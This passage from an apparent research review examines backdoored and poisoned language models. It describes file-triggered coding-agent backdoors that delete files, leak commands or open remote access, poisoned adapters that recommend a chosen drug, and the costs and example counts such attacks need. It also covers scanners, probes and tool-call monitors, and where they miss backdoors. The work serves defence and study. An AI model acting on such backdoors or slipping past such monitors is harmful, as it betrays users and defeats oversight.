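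The amount of attack data also differs enormously. Poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens means 100 million poisoned tokens, and the 70B replications trained on more than 130 million tokens of answers, including the normal ones. Many of the attacks in earlier sections used between ten and a few hundred poisoned examples, often with LoRA, which produced more fragile backdoors in the 15-backdoor experiments. These attacks may well fade faster when a user trains the model further.

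Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in large training runs to see what survives. Someone adapting a downloaded model could do the same on a small scale by installing a harmless backdoor with a known trigger in a copy, fine-tuning that copy as planned, and measuring the ASR before and after. This would be a rough guide at best, because a supplier's backdoor could be harder to remove if it was trained for longer or into all the weights.

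## Demonstrations in working tools, studies of users and reports from the field

People usually run a downloaded model inside another program, such as a coding assistant that can edit files or a tool that sorts security alerts. That program determines how much damage a manipulated output can do, so several researchers have tested poisoned models in working tools or simple imitations of them. The actual damage also depends on whether people act on the outputs, and on whether anyone outside a laboratory is carrying out such attacks.

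### Coding agents triggered by a file

*Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), warned that poisoned datasets and models can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. Three of the same researchers also worked with Northeastern University on a detailed experiment, described in *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). As in *SilentCall* and the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, the threat is that an agent runs a command the user never asked for.

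The experimenters used LoRA to put backdoors into two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. They ran the models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three harnesses that developers use for real work. A harness passes the user's request to the model and carries out the model's tool calls. The trigger was in the name or contents of a file, so the agent came across it during an ordinary task without the user typing anything unusual. Depending on the version, the agent deleted the user's working files, leaked every command the user typed afterwards, or gave the attacker remote access.

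The two poison budgets were roughly 600 and 1,200 examples, equal to 25% and 50% of the number of clean examples (about 2,400). On tasks like those in the training data, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 86% and 100% with either budget. On five unfamiliar open-source projects, it was 33% to 63% with the smaller budget and 84% to 95% with the larger one. Testing only on familiar tasks would have made 600 examples look sufficient. The agents almost never ran the malicious command without the trigger. In the one exception among 12 combinations of model, budget and behaviour, the false-trigger rate averaged 5%, and all the false triggers came from a single project.

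Syros and colleagues conclude that a few poisoned examples are not enough for a modern coding agent. The larger budget is close to the roughly one thousand examples *SilentCall* usually needed. But *Malice in Agentland* reports that a small number of poisoned demonstrations made agents leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time. The tasks may explain the difference, since the coding agents had to work through many steps in projects they had never seen. The *Kerkoporta* results also don't establish a minimum, because 25% was the smallest budget reported.

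The harness also made a large difference. Backdoors trained on Claude Code conversations worked 97% and 91% of the time in Claude Code for the two models, 74% and 77% in Pi, and 37% and 63% in Codex. Another version of the backdoor depended on a tool that only Claude Code offers. It worked in 63% and 95% of triggered tests when the tool was available, but never when the experimenters removed the tool or switched to Pi. A company whose developers use Claude Code would therefore miss this backdoor if it tested the model in a harness without that tool, even if it knew the trigger.

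Syros and colleagues studied agents that run without supervision and treated human intervention as outside their scope, so the experiment leaves out one obvious safeguard, a person who approves each command. The models' written reasoning also mentioned the trigger before the malicious command. When the poisoned examples lacked this reasoning, the ASR on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one. So anyone who read the reasoning would have had a good chance of noticing this attack, although the paper suggests that attackers may find ways to hide it.

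### Whether the poisoned agents really improved

According to the abstract of *Kerkoporta*, the backdoored models can outperform the clean ones on standard benchmarks, which would give people a reason to install them. After adding the backdoor, the experimenters briefly trained each model with reinforcement learning on harmless coding tasks to restore its abilities. The scores below are average rewards out of 100.

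| Model and benchmark | Original model | After backdoor training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9B, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9B, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

The final score is higher than the original in only one of the four rows. The larger model also scores higher than the original on TerminalBench-Lite if runs that exceeded the time limit are left out, but a user would experience those runs as failures. The original model is not a matched control because it had none of the extra training, and a clean model given the same reinforcement learning might have improved just as much.

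For the same reason, the poison may not have caused the initial drop. Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their scores by about five points, and the average drop here was 5.9. The result for persistence is clearer. After reinforcement learning, the ASR went from 95% to 96% for the smaller model and stayed at 84% for the larger one, though this was a mild test of only 12 to 22 steps.

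### Ten examples, $100 and an hour

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software company Semgrep, demonstrated a much cheaper attack. Digital Trends, citing The Register, reports that she first fine-tuned an open model to switch between JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then trained a model to write code with a flaw that allows remote code execution. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make it do this reliably. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

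The Digital Trends account doesn't include a success rate, so "reliably" could mean 60% or 99%. It also doesn't mention an unpoisoned control model, which matters because language models sometimes write insecure code without poisoning. It doesn't describe a trigger either. If the model wrote flawed code for every request, the result would be an always-on bias rather than a backdoor.

A threshold of ten examples is still plausible. Sun and colleagues also used ten, though only to insert a name or word. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a security company's blog post, cites a backdoor in a code model that took about 20 poisoned examples out of 450,000. A model can probably learn to write a common programming mistake more easily than to add an unrelated command partway through a long task, which may be why the coding agents needed so many more examples.

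### An assistant that dismisses security alerts

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical security team that uses a language model to decide which alerts need investigation. The team replaces its model with a fine-tuned version that scores better on a benchmark, without knowing that someone had trained it to dismiss every alert about a user called Alice.

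To test this, they invented 1,000 short alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. They then added 100 malicious alerts about Alice, mislabelled as benign, and fine-tuned two open models on the combined data.

| Training | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed, Llama | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
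| Clean alerts | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Clean and poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

The attack appears less effective after subtracting the clean controls' results. The corrected success is 80 points for Llama but only 29 for Qwen, because the clean Qwen model already dismissed most of Alice's malicious alerts.

A more serious doubt is that the poisoned models may have dismissed every alert from every user. Since 85% of the ordinary alerts were benign, a model that called every alert benign would score about 85%, and both poisoned models scored 82.7%. The untrained Qwen model scored 17.3% and never called one of Alice's alerts benign, which is what would happen if it called everything malicious. The two Qwen scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the untrained model called every alert malicious and the poisoned one called every alert benign.

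Karlsen and Eilertsen report only overall accuracy, not how often the poisoned models dismissed malicious alerts about other users, which would settle this. If the models dismissed every alert, the experiment produced a broken classifier, and a real team would soon notice that it received no alerts. The alerts were also artificially simple, and nobody connected the models to a working security system. The scenario is realistic, but this experiment is weak evidence that the attack would work as described.

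### Adapters that recommend a chosen drug

People often share LoRA's added matrices as small files called adapters. In *The Philosopher's Stone*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Dong, Xue and colleagues tested whether an attacker could distribute a backdoor this way. They trained adapters for two families of open models, LLaMA and ChatGLM2, with up to 33 billion parameters.

In one demonstration, researchers loaded a poisoned adapter into an agent built with LangChain, a popular framework that lets language models operate other software. When the user's request contained the trigger, the agent downloaded a program chosen by the attacker in up to 86% of tests. The tests used a harmless public script in place of malware. A second agent carried out a phishing attack on a particular person. In a third experiment, the researchers trained medical adapters on data that included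 100 poisoned examples, or 1% of the total. When the trigger was present, these adapters recommended the attacker's chosen drug more than 92.5% of the time.

The cost is low because an attacker can train an adapter on a gaming graphics card. Full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model takes eight data-centre processors and hundreds of dollars, according to Dong and colleagues. Some adapters trained for LLaMA also worked in other models derived from it, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly which version a victim will use.

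GPT-4 and human raters judged the poisoned adapters' answers to be about as good as those of clean adapters, or better, which matters for whether people would download them. The raters judged only the quality of the answers, so their ratings don't show whether a patient would believe the drug recommendation or whether a doctor would catch it. The models are several years old, and 86% is the best result reported for the download attack, not an average.

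### What a demonstration establishes

A working demonstration proves that an attack is possible with certain resources, which puts an upper limit on its cost. If one researcher can make a model write vulnerable code for $100, a defender can't assume that only governments or large companies can afford the attack.

Demonstrations are much less informative about reliability. Researchers usually refine an attack until it works and then publish that version, so another attacker who tries something similar may do worse. Changing the random seed can also change the result considerably, as repeated runs in *SilentCall* showed. A demonstration also can't be used to estimate how often real attackers use the method, because the researchers chose to carry out the attack.

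### How people respond to manipulated answers

Developers can reject insecure code, and readers can disagree with biased answers. To measure how often they do, experimenters have to give people a manipulated model and observe their responses.

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 30 professional developers each completed three programming tasks. Those who used a poisoned chat assistant were more likely to put insecure code in their programs than those who used a code-completion tool or no tool. A separate survey of 238 developers and computer science students found that AI coding assistants were widely used and that people tended to overlook the risk of poisoning. The experiment is good evidence that professional experience doesn't fully protect developers, but with 30 people split between several conditions, it is too small to estimate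 precisely how much poisoned code would end up in real software.

Fisher and colleagues (2025) studied opinions instead of code in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. About 300 American Democrats and Republicans discussed political questions with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. Participants' opinions and decisions moved towards the model's bias, even when it conflicted with their party's position. The experimenters created the bias by adding instructions to the prompt, not by fine-tuning.

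This difference matters for estimating the effect of an attack, though not to the person reading the answer, who sees only the text. A prompted model can be biased in every answer, while many of the fine-tuned models in earlier sections showed the target behaviour only some of the time. Fisher and colleagues measured how biased answers can affect people, but not how reliably a poisoned model would produce them. Measuring both together would require an experiment in which one group uses a fine-tuned model with a known ASR and a comparable group uses its clean control.

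### From attack success to harm

Besides the ASR, harm depends on how often the trigger appears and on what happens after the model has produced its output. A simple estimate is

harmful events = tasks × share with the trigger × ASR × share of outputs that take effect

Suppose that people give each of two poisoned models a million tasks. The following figures are invented for illustration.

| | Secret phrase in a file | Common topic |
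|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with the trigger | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| ASR | 95% | 20% |
| Target outputs | 9.5 | 2,000 |
| Share that take effect | 90% | 10% |
| Harmful events | About 9 | 200 |

The attack with the lower ASR causes over twenty times as many harmful events. It may still do less damage, because nine stolen sets of company passwords could be more harmful than 200 people buying a different phone. Success rates don't measure severity, so it has to be assessed separately.

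The share of tasks that contain the trigger is especially hard to estimate because the attacker may be able to change it. An attacker who puts the trigger in a popular open-source project could greatly increase the number of coding agents that encounter it.

The last term in the formula depends on the tool and the people using it. Syros and colleagues measured part of it by counting an attack as successful only if the command had its intended effect on the machine. In one setting, the agent issued the command in 41% of tests but the attack succeeded in 33%, because some commands contained errors. Requiring a person to approve each command would lower the success rate further without changing the model.

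Repeated use can also make the risk higher or lower than the ASR. A backdoored coding agent that encounters the trigger several times is more likely to run the malicious command at least once, as in any-of-k counting. For an intruder who relies on a poisoned alert assistant, repetition lowers the chance of success, because a single alert that gets through may be enough to expose the attack. With an ASR of 90% and five alerts, the chance that the assistant dismisses all of them is 59%. This calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is unlikely if the alerts are very similar.

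### Malware in model files and software packages

Reports of "malicious models" often concern ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code from model poisoning, in which the model has learned to behave badly when a trigger appears. An attacker hides malicious code in a file, and the code may run when someone opens it. It can steal passwords even if the model never produces any text. A poisoned model may contain no malicious program, because the behaviour is in the same weights that produce its normal answers.

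The best-known scan figures count models that contain malicious code. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found such code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of open models. That is less than 0.04%, and it doesn't measure how many models have been trained to produce an attacker's outputs.

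At such a low rate, even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. A scanner that found all 400 malicious files in a million but also flagged 1% of the clean ones would raise about 10,400 alarms, about 10,000 of them false. The number of flagged files is therefore a poor measure of how common attacks are, and someone would have to inspect each flagged file before counting it as an attack. Learned backdoors would be harder to confirm, because inspectors would have no program to examine.

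Two incidents from late 2026 show how easily the two threats can be confused, since both involved tools for AI agents:

- On 17 November, an attacker published two versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework package that contained a program for stealing passwords and access tokens. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the package has about 190,000 downloads a month, and three security companies caught the malicious versions.
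- On 29 October, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. It planted a key that could let the attacker log in to the user's computer. Cursor put the number of affected users at 5,000 at most, as Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports.

Neither attacker needed to alter a language model. The malicious code ran regardless of what the model wrote, so retraining or replacing the model would not have helped. The damage could still resemble that from a backdoored coding agent, which can also expose passwords or give an attacker control of a machine. An investigator who finds that credentials were stolen from a computer with an AI agent would need to examine both the software and the model before blaming either.

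In the PoisonGPT demonstration of 2023, staff at Mithril Security uploaded a model to a public repository that they had manipulated to insert a false claim into its answers. They changed its weights directly instead of fine-tuning it, so the case is evidence that a repository can host a manipulated model, but not that poisoned training data has harmed anyone.

### What the lack of confirmed cases is worth

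None of these incidents is a confirmed case of harm from targeted manipulation through fine-tuning. At Hugging Face's suggestion, Dong and colleagues checked a platform for reporting vulnerabilities and found no reports of backdoored adapters. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft said in November 2026 that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus, a technique that installs a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. Lazarus involves no retraining, so Microsoft's statement doesn't cover poisoned fine-tuning.

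These reports are weak evidence that attacks are rare, because backdoors are designed to go unnoticed. Suppose ten backdoored models are in use and each has a 5% chance of being discovered and reported within a year. The chance of no reports that year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each model's chance of being discovered and reported were 50%, the chance of no reports would be about 0.1%. How strong the evidence is therefore depends on how likely someone is to find and report a backdoor, and for language models that probability is unknown.

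Attackers may also have little reason to poison a model. The password-stealing package reached a large audience without any model training, and its effect didn't depend on a trigger or an attack success rate. Ordinary malware is an easier way to steal credentials as long as enough of it gets past security checks. Poisoning a model is more attractive when the attacker wants to influence what it writes, such as its product recommendations, or when better software security blocks easier attacks.

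Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, said of the Lazarus research that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence", according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. He still thought that the research warranted preparation. This seems a reasonable position on poisoned fine-tuning as well. The demonstrations are strong enough to justify precautions that also protect against ordinary malware, such as limiting what an agent can access, but they can't be used to estimate how many manipulated models are in use.

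## Trials of detection when the trigger is unknown

The lack of confirmed attacks is reassuring only if testers would probably have found a backdoor that someone else had planted. The attack success rate (ASR) can't show this, because only someone who knows the trigger and the target behaviour can calculate it. A company that downloads a model usually knows neither, so it has to look for signs of manipulation in whatever it can see, such as the training data, the weights or the model's outputs. Researchers have tested detection methods that use each of these, nearly always on backdoors that they or other researchers had planted for experiments.

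### The odds of finding a backdoor by random testing

The chance that random tests include a rare trigger at least once follows the any-of-k formula. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, 10,000 random tests have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99999^10,000) of including it. A 95% chance takes about 300,000 tests. Detection also requires the model to respond to the trigger and the tester to notice. With an ASR of 50%, the chance that 10,000 tests produce the target behaviour falls to about 5%. A secret string of random characters would be far rarer than one input in 100,000, so random testing would almost never find it.

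With a common trigger, testers may see the behaviour without recognising it as manipulation. If 1% of requests ask for a poem and the model names a chosen country in 40% of its poems, 10,000 random tests will produce about 40 examples, but these may look normal because poems do mention countries. Comparison with a clean control would reveal the difference, but someone who has only downloaded the finished model rarely has one.

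### Measures for a detector

A detector is any procedure that flags some models, training examples or outputs as suspicious. Four measures describe how well it works:

- the detection rate, which is the share of manipulated items that it flags;
- the false alarm rate, which is the share of clean items that it flags;
- both rates on triggers and behaviours that its developers didn't use when they designed it;
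- the share of alarms that are true, which also depends on how common manipulation is.

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that, in a small trial, labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean models "suspicious". Its false alarm rate is 100% if "suspicious" counts as an alarm and zero if it counts as a pass.

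To measure performance on unseen triggers, developers need to finalize the detector before they build the test cases. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, wrote down a rule for finding trigger words from the weights alone, then tested it on trigger designs created afterwards. In two small models, the rule's top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. This is a stronger test than most, but 14 successes out of 14 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. The rule also ranks the whole vocabulary, so some word comes first even in a clean model, and a tester would still need a way to tell whether the top candidate is a trigger.

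### How many alarms would be true

Let π be the share of models that are manipulated, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are true is then

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

*Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, provides realistic values for D and F. The paper tests checks that AI agents built to find models with the Lazarus backdoor, which an attacker installs by editing a few neurons. Without the original model for comparison, the checks flagged 91.4% of the edited models (D) and 9.7% of the clean ones (F). The rates might differ for fine-tuned backdoors, but they can be used to estimate what would happen if a repository scanned 10,000 models with a detector of this quality.

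| Manipulated models | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 914 | 873 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 91 | 960 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 969 | 0.9% |

For half the alarms to be true when one model in 1,000 is manipulated, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. By the rule of thumb for zero hits, developers would have to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm just to establish that the rate was below 0.1%, and the trials described here used far fewer.

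A second check on the flagged models would reduce false alarms. With the same two rates, it would leave about 8 true alarms and 94 false ones in the last row. These figures assume that the two checks make independent errors, which is unlikely if both examine the same weights.

### Inspecting the training data

A developer who controls the fine-tuning can look for poisoned examples before training starts. If the answers openly show the target behaviour, such as praise for one brand, a language model can find and remove those examples. This works less well when no single example reveals the behaviour. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, cites experiments in which a student model picked up traits such as political censorship from its teacher's answers, even after the experimenters had filtered out the documents that obviously showed those traits. The paper's own method, GradDiff,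 identified the poisoned trait in test data without advance information about what it was. However, the test material included clean datasets as well as poisoned ones, and a developer checking a single contributed dataset may have no clean one to compare it with.

A trial fine-tune on a contributed dataset alone can also miss a backdoor, as *Homeopathic Learning* showed.

The search is easier once someone has caught the model misbehaving. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which starts from one piece of insecure code a model has written. It summarises the flaw, searches the training data for the 500 files most likely to contain the same logic, and uses a language model to assess each one. The developers hid a few poisoned examples among more than a million Python files. CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of them,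 and removing the files it flagged brought the ASR close to zero. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost roughly a third of a dollar.

The three flaws in the test also occur in ordinary code, so some harmless files will contain the same pattern. But CodeTracer can flag at most 500 files, or 0.05% of a million, so its false alarm rate over the whole collection will be low however badly the language model judges them. The share of flagged files that are poisoned would be more informative.

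### Probes that read the model's internal state

A tester with the weights can run the model and examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic used this method on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers gave a model a question asking whether it was a helpful AI, followed by "yes" in one version and "no" in another. They subtracted one internal state from the other to get a direction in the space of possible internal states. To score a new prompt, they measured how far the model's state lay along that direction just before it began to answer.

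This probe used no information about the trigger or the target behaviour, yet it separated prompts that set off the backdoor from other prompts almost perfectly. Its AUROC was 99.3%, which means a randomly chosen prompt that set off the backdoor scored higher than a randomly chosen prompt that did not 99.3% of the time. The same method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

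The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most worked poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. They concluded that the backdoor had left an unusually prominent signal in these models that many simple methods could detect. They warned that its prominence might be a side effect of how they had inserted the backdoor.

A probe of this kind can detect an attack only when a triggered prompt arrives, so it works as a monitor rather than a scanner. An AUROC also doesn't set an alarm threshold. A user without any triggered prompts can choose a threshold that gives few false alarms on ordinary prompts, but can't check how many attacks it would miss.

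### "Ghost Hunt" and the difference between detecting and controlling

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether directions like these could switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used steering, which changes a model's output by adding a direction to its internal state as it runs.

Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but building one requires knowing the trigger.

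Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks could miss the damage that steering did to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right option even when it can no longer write a good paragraph. This is a problem for many experiments in earlier sections, which relied on multiple-choice scores to show that poisoning or a repair had left a model's abilities intact.

The steering result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because a direction that can detect a trigger may not be able to suppress the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined both detection and suppression in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. When the models' activations were broken down into separate features, some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing them didn't necessarily affect the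 language of the output. Removing certain other features did suppress the switch.

### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

Probes still need a triggered prompt. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tried to recover the trigger from the model itself. Their scanner for Microsoft relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

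1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and samples 510 outputs with different decoding settings. Some of these outputs reproduce training examples, often poisoned ones.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the piece, the output becomes more predictable, and it differs from the model's usual answer.
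4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the output by more than a set amount.

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models (88%) that repeated a hostile sentence when triggered, and none of the 13 clean models. It also flagged five of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. In four of those five, it recovered much or all of the real trigger. In the fifth, it found a different string that at least doubled the rate of insecure code.

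A tester often doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model family, a single trigger token activated the behaviour about half the time. Low near-trigger accuracy therefore makes a backdoor easier to find.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier detectors on the models with the hostile sentence.

| Model family | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
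|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Both earlier detectors did worse than their developers had reported, and ICLScan found none of these backdoors unless the testers gave it the exact target behaviour. The comparison with BAIT is approximate because its percentages fit 13 models per family, while the paper lists 12.

The 88% detection rate comes from 41 models that varied little. All had the same trigger and the same hostile sentence, and most differed only in the base model, the fine-tuning method or the random seed. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as 23%. The scanner also needed a different scoring rule for each behaviour, one that compared sentences and one that counted security flaws. A tester who suspects neither behaviour would have to guess which rule to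 use, or run many rules and accept more false alarms.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The scanner also can't examine a model that is available only through an online service. A topic trigger would probably be harder to recover than a fixed phrase, because no single piece of text has to recur in the poisoned examples.

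Another method can point towards a trigger without activating it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a Llama-2 model with the same hostile-sentence backdoor. The method's top-ranked group of prompts resembled the trigger, but none of them produced the sentence. For a backdoor that responded to lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method produced a group of prompts about playing an archaic character. Someone who knows the triggers can see that both results are close, but a tester who doesn't could treat them only as clues.

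### Comparing a model with its original

A tester who also has the model from before fine-tuning can compare the two. Help Net Security quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers behind Lazarus, as saying "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He thinks reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights.

Comparing a model's weights with the original's is more useful for detecting direct edits than poisoned fine-tuning. An edit like Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons, and these stand out. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so a difference from the original doesn't show that anything is wrong.

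Pallakonda and colleagues studied *SilentCall*, a coding agent that uploads credentials from a certain year onwards. They trained a clean control with the same recipe and used a statistical scale to measure how far each model's weights had moved from those of the original model.

| Model size | Clean control | Poisoned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
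| 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned model moved further at both sizes, and the gap remained between models trained for the same number of steps. But the larger clean model moved about four times as far as the smaller poisoned one, so no single threshold would work for both sizes. The audit depends on a matching control, which a tester can train only if the publisher has described the training honestly and in detail.

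A tester may learn more from which neurons changed than from the total amount of change. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that comparing individual neurons with those of the base model helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors.

### Monitoring tool calls

An agent can't steal credentials without issuing a command, so a monitor can look for the harmful command instead of the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor that does this. A small classifier labels every tool call safe, warning or critical. For each critical call, a language model then checks whether the user's request justified it, based on the surrounding conversation. The classifier's training data didn't include the malicious command.

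The test set had 10,007 tool calls, a mix of legitimate commands and malicious uploads.

| Monitor | Malicious calls detected | Legitimate calls flagged | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With a judge of 2 billion parameters | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With a judge of 0.8 billion parameters | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

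The judge makes the monitor much more practical by removing most of the false alarms. For an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day, the classifier alone would raise about 164 false alarms, while the recommended version with the 2-billion-parameter judge would raise about 17. However, the smallest judge let through two malicious calls that the classifier had caught.

Every malicious call was the same upload placed in a different conversation, so the 100% detection rate shows that the monitor reliably catches this one command, but not how it would handle a different theft or a command that deletes files. The false alarm rate is better supported, since the legitimate calls covered thousands of different commands. This kind of monitor can't catch a model whose target behaviour is text, such as a biased product recommendation.

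Pallakonda and colleagues also tried to make the agent issue the malicious command before deployment. They gave it ordinary requests without the trigger and raised the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models issued the command in 2% to 4% of samples, while the clean control never did in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, about 150 samples give a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. Random testing would need about 300,000 inputs for the same chance of hitting a trigger that appears in one input in 100,000.

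However, the experimenters knew the command and searched for it by name. A tester who didn't know it would have to recognise it among the strange outputs that a high temperature produces. The classifier could probably help, but the experimenters haven't tested this combination on other commands.

Standard alignment benchmarks, by contrast, didn't expose the backdoor. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of the clean control. On XSTest, which checks for exaggerated refusals, the poisoned models did better than the control.

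### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, one group plants a behaviour in a model and investigators try to find out what is wrong with the model. The investigators can follow up on odd answers instead of only running a fixed set of tests.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the procedure Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones, and identified all three saboteurs while flagging neither harmless model. With so few models, the true detection rate could be as low as 44% and the false alarm rate as high as 66%.

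The saboteurs were also not trained to hide what they were doing. A backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger gives an auditor far less to investigate, so the result is better evidence about detecting general misconduct than about detecting targeted manipulation.

Knowing the target behaviour may not be enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out which situation, such as a particular year, set off a known bad action. They searched for changes to the model's internal state that produced the action, then tried to interpret those changes. The method recovered the trigger in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic ones.

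### Why planted backdoors may be easier to find

Researchers tested most of these detectors on backdoors built to work reliably. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, trained their models until they had fully learned the behaviour, and the *SilentCall* backdoor worked almost every time. But many of the task-level attacks in PoisonForge succeeded less than half the time. A weaker association between trigger and behaviour may leave a fainter trace in the weights and change the output less when a tester happens to find the trigger. Nobody has shown how quickly detection rates fall as the ASR falls.

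Researchers also tend to reuse the same examples. Anthropic's probes, Microsoft's scanner and the activation-matching method all used versions of the hostile-sentence backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. A detector that works on this backdoor might be responding to backdoors in general, or only to the effects of training a model to repeat one sentence after a fixed marker. Testing it on a new trigger with a different kind of behaviour could show which, but testing more models with the same backdoor can't.

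Testers' knowledge can also help a detector that isn't given the trigger. Testers decide whether to compare sentences or count security flaws, which command to search for, and when a result is close enough to count. BAIT and ICLScan performed worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested them, which suggests that such choices affect performance, though differences between the models could also explain the drop.

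False alarm rates may rise too. The clean models in these trials were mostly standard releases or controls trained with a known recipe. A public repository contains thousands of models fine-tuned for legitimate but unusual purposes. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their refusals. All of these models differ from the original weights, and many behave strangely by design, so a detector that looks for unusual changes could easily flag them.
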